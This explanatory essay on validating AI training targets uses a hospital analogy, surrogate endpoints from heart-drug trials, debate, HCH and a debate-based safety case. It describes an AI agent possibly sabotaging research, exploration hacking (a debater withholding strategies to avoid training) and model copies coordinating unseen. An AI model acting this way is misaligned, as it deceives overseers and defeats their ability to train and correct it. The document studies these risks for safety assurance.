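Depth tests give this assumption some support but can't rule out a late discovery. To estimate how often these occur, the hospital could collect old allocation rules that expert panels approved and researchers then studied for decades, and count how often the later work overturned the approval. If that happened in none of 30 cases, the rate for such rules is below about 10%, with 95% confidence. But this evidence covers decades, not a thousand years, and people wrote those rules, while a trained system may write drafts whose flaws are unusually hard for panels to notice.

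The ten-level tree needs weaker assumptions, because short answers determine its verdict. As with debate, any record that leads to a false verdict contains a false answer that a person could expose in 15 minutes, though finding that answer is difficult. No short question would settle what the panel would think in its nine-hundredth year. A hospital that wants its system certified therefore has a reason to specify a tree, even if it thinks the panel would be wiser.

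Random checks are likely to find a falsified answer if the tree is robust. The hospital could test robustness on small trees, since one with four levels below the top takes 121 judgments, or about 30 hours. Staff could change the few answers they expect to do the most damage, then have people redo every step that depends on them. Random changes would be too mild a test, because a dishonest prover chooses which answers to falsify. A good result would not show that the ten-level tree is equally robust.

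Debate finds the false answer if the critic is able and willing to point it out. According to Chen and colleagues, this requires that both models have the right incentives to debate, that they are equally capable, and that one of them is truthful. They find the last assumption particularly worrying. A reviewer could ask the hospital to plant 200 errors in sound arguments and count how many the critic exposes. If it exposes 190, that is good evidence about the kinds of error people know how to plant, but weaker evidence about other kinds, or about a critic that can tell a planted error from a real one.

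### Heart drugs that passed the intermediate test

Medical regulators often have to decide before they know the outcome that matters. They may rely on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as heart rhythm that stands in for an outcome such as survival. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows that relying on a surrogate endpoint can go badly wrong.

People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so suppressing the extra beats with drugs seemed a reasonable way to try to save lives. *Preliminary report* (1989) describes a trial in which researchers tried up to three drugs on each of 2,309 patients and suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them. They then randomly assigned those patients to receive either the drug that had worked for them or a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide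 died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). The researchers stopped that part of the trial. Journal Watch (1991) gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the two drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

The drugs had suppressed the extra beats in every patient who entered this comparison, so they would have passed a test of heart rhythm. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* uses them to illustrate the surrogate paradox, in which a treatment improves the surrogate, and a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse.

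Training toward a 40-hour verdict could have the same effect. A 40-hour panel may usually like the same ordinary drafts that a thousand-year panel would. Training then produces drafts that the 40-hour panel likes more, but they could be worse.

*Informed decision‐making* sets out the criteria that Prentice proposed for a valid surrogate. The main one is that the surrogate must capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome:

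risk, given the surrogate and the treatment = risk, given the surrogate alone

Once doctors know a patient's heart rhythm, learning which treatment the patient received should not improve their estimate of the risk of death. Encainide and flecainide did not meet this condition, because patients on the drugs had fewer extra heartbeats but died more often.

In the hospital's case, the treatment is training. Once the reviewer knows that a draft scored 75% with the 40-hour panel, it shouldn't matter whether a surgeon or a system trained to get high scores wrote it. There is good reason to think it does, because training favours whatever raises the score, including flaws the panel misses. The hospital therefore can't validate the 40-hour verdict using only drafts that people wrote.

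According to *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, Prentice's criteria are still conceptually important but of limited practical use, and statisticians have since developed other methods. Checking a surrogate against the true outcome still requires some data on that outcome. The heart researchers could make this check because they had counted deaths, but the hospital cannot because it has no thousand-year verdicts.

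American drug regulation accounts for this difference. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can grant a drug accelerated approval if its effect on a surrogate is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. This has given patients access to life-saving cancer treatments a median of 3.1 years sooner, according to FDA's *Project Confirm*. But RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that the agency won't consider accelerated approval if an adequate trial of the drug's clinical benefit isn't feasible, a standard under which the hospital would not be considered.

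Regulators may not insist on a good outcome even when they can measure it. The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR, 2024) describes a study of 46 cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After more than five years, 43% had shown a clinical benefit in confirmatory trials, yet the FDA had converted 63% to regular approval.

### A safety case that depends on a computation nobody runs

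A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a given setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) work out what a safety case would need if a developer relied on debate. Their example is an AI agent that does AI research inside the company that built it and might sabotage that research. It works in a data centre with no outside connection, perhaps for 12 hours at a time, and sends back something like a research paper, after which the developers reset the data centre.

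The case rests on four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play.
2. Debaters that play this well are wrong in at most a small fraction of cases, ε′.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. In this setting, an error rate of ε can't cause unacceptable harm.

Claim 2 introduces the unobserved target. The developer can't compare most of the agent's answers with the truth, so the sketch compares debate with a computation called M. M would generate every possible argument and counterargument and use a simulated human judge to evaluate each line of argument, which would take far too much computation to run. The developer then has to show that the agent's answers match those of M, or of a slightly altered M, and that the answers from that computation are mostly true. The agent may therefore fail because it doesn't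 match M or, as with specification error, because M is wrong.

Buhl and colleagues want a mathematical proof of the match with M. The later theorem about prover-estimator debate supplies part of this proof if its conditions hold. They suggest testing whether M's answers are true through trial debates on questions with known answers, though judges who do well in mathematics may do worse in other subjects. A false claim could also survive in M if a word changes meaning between branches and each judge sees only one branch. Prover-estimator debate also requires M to be stable. Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to show this, and they leave that part of the evidence blank.

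Claim 1 has another large gap. A debater might avoid trying a strategy that would score well, so that training never reinforces it. For example, it might never use certain good counterarguments, to keep people from learning of them. Researchers call this exploration hacking. One proposed test is to keep the first debater fixed and train its opponent further. If the first debater's reward doesn't fall much, that is some evidence against exploration hacking, but Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to rule it out reliably.

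Errors in the target also keep adding up. Ignoring constant factors, the sketch bounds the total loss by

ρ × k × √T + ρ × ε′ × T

The first part is Christiano's bound for low-stakes decisions, in which ρ is the largest loss one decision can cause. The second part grows in proportion to the number of decisions, T. Retraining more often reduces the first part by shortening the delay k, but it doesn't reduce the second, because retraining uses the same imperfect target.

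Claim 4 depends on how the errors are spread across runs. Suppose successful sabotage takes 30 bad actions in a run of 1,000, and 1% of actions are bad. If bad actions occur independently, the chance of 30 or more in one run is less than one in a million. But an average of 1% over 100 runs is also consistent with 99 perfect runs and one in which every action is bad. Resetting the data centre after each run is meant to make coordination harder, though copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating.

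Buhl and colleagues don't consider the argument strong with current techniques. They also exclude questions that involve value judgments, partly because they expect people to have less systematic bias about AI research. A transplant rule involves many value judgments, so before reusing the argument, the hospital would have to show that surgeons' shared biases don't determine the verdict.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) objects to how AI researchers generally use safety cases. In other safety-critical industries, engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. Alignment researchers have tended to write theirs after development, to justify releasing a system. On this view, the hospital should start its case while still writing the panel's instructions. It might then notice that the instructions leave out patients at other hospitals, an error that no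 later test of the estimator would reveal.

### Whether to keep a standard that nobody can check

Defenders of an idealized target say that it lets later discoveries count as evidence of error. Suppose the hospital defines the right answer as the 40-hour panel's verdict, and a surgeon then makes the 2,000-hour discovery that some doctors list their patients early. By the hospital's definition, the estimator was right to prefer Draft B and still is. If the target is instead the thousand-year verdict, the discovery is evidence that the estimator was wrong, and the hospital has a reason to retrain it.

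An explicit target also makes theorems possible. Chen and colleagues can prove that random checks will probably expose a false claim about a robust deliberation, but only because the deliberation has a definite result even if nobody runs it. The ARC researcher similarly says that aligning a powerful AI requires, among other things, "something to align to", which should be a mathematically well-defined function that scores outputs but may be slow and impractical to compute.

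A critic can reply that the hospital should claim only what it can demonstrate. It could say that it trained the estimator to predict the 40-hour panel, and report how well it does so. A reviewer could confirm both statements. If someone later found a flaw in the panel's judgment, the hospital could choose a better target. Defenders would ask what makes the new target better, if the old one was correct by definition. The hospital could point to observable results, such as how many patients die while waiting. But somebody still has to weigh those deaths against fairness to the patients who have waited longest, which was part of the panel's job.

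The ARC researcher prefers a more local ideal to an imagined committee of great minds. The AI would help people stay safe and learn about the world, and leave questions they can't yet answer to their future selves. The hospital could train toward the verdict its panel will give in five years, after seeing how the rule has worked. A reviewer could eventually compare the prediction with the real verdict, as the heart researchers compared heart rhythm with deaths. But a system can influence people who will really meet. The researcher thinks that distinguishing between making the world better and making people think it is better is an unsolved technical problem, and that the choice of target is the most neglected part of ARC's agenda.

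### What could count as evidence against HCH

Another criticism is that an ideal can protect a scheme from refutation. When Ought's relay teams solved only four of 40 programming puzzles, a defender of HCH could say that ten-minute shifts approximated it poorly. If defenders explain every failed experiment this way, no experiment can count against HCH.

Part of the trouble is that people use HCH for different purposes. *Humans Consulting HCH* presents it as a precise model of a person's enlightened judgment, a definition people can test against their intuitions about good judgment. Others treat HCH as a plan for building an AI system, which experiments can test, or as a model of computation, which requires proofs. The relay result is evidence about the plan but has little bearing on whether the definition is good.

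One critic argued that ordinary companies already provide better evidence than any experiment, because they have strong reasons to divide work well and still do it badly. For example, a business owner and a lawyer working together will usually write a worse contract than an owner who knows the law. This critic had expected the relay to fail, but a defender of HCH had predicted, before anyone played, that ten minutes would be too short for one of the harder puzzles, and thought 30 minutes would work much better. So the result gave neither of them much reason to change their mind, just as the 40-hour verdicts give the reviewer no reason to prefer F to G.

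The defender thought HCH would have advantages that companies lack. Copies of one person share the same goals, can work out an elaborate procedure once and reuse it everywhere, and can far outnumber the people any company could employ. The critic answered that organizations tend to get worse as they grow, and that anyone can defend a failing method by saying it might work at an enormous scale.

They also disagreed about how much shared goals would help. One participant described housemates who trusted each other but spent hours each week negotiating rules during the pandemic. The housemates solved the problem by estimating the infection risk of each activity and charging for it. Even people who want the same thing have trouble finding out how much something will burden someone else. Another participant replied that HCH could do a great deal of this work, because its labour is free.

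The critic's most serious objection is to HCH itself. A worker deep in the tree might ignore the question and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is persuasive, others will pass it up whether or not it is true. In a huge tree, the messages that reach the top may be the ones that are best at getting passed on. A better approximation of HCH would reproduce this fault.

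A more useful experiment would test something the two sides disagree about. Researchers could give teams of 10, 100 and 1,000 copies of one model time to develop a shared procedure, then have them answer questions with known answers. Judging by their arguments, the defender should expect accuracy to rise with team size, and the critic should expect it to level off or fall. Both should write down beforehand which results would change their minds.

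### What to put on the certificate

The FDA's label for a drug with accelerated approval names the surrogate and warns that continued approval may depend on confirming the benefit. The hospital's reviewer could likewise name the judgment people measured and list the assumptions that connect it to the target.

| Statement | Can the reviewer sign it? |
|---|---|
| The specification names the judges, their evidence and the rule for stopping | Yes, after reading it |
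| A random draw chose which pairs the panel reviewed | Yes, after checking the records |
| The estimator's typical miss was 12 points on 200 held-back 40-hour verdicts | Yes, for the kinds of drafts in the sample |
| If a wrong verdict requires at least 1% false answers, the spot checks had a 95% chance of exposing it | Yes, if the condition stays in the sentence |
| The estimator is within 10 points of the thousand-year verdict | No, unless the certificate states an assumption that implies it |
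| Draft B is the better rule for patients | No, because the panel's instructions may be wrong |

The FDA's warning can lead to a confirmatory trial, but no trial will produce the thousand-year verdict. The certificate therefore needs other conditions for withdrawal. It could lapse whenever the hospital retrains the drafting system, since the new drafts may have new flaws. The hospital could also pay for an occasional 2,560-hour review of a randomly chosen pair, and decide in advance how many reversals would make it stop using the system.
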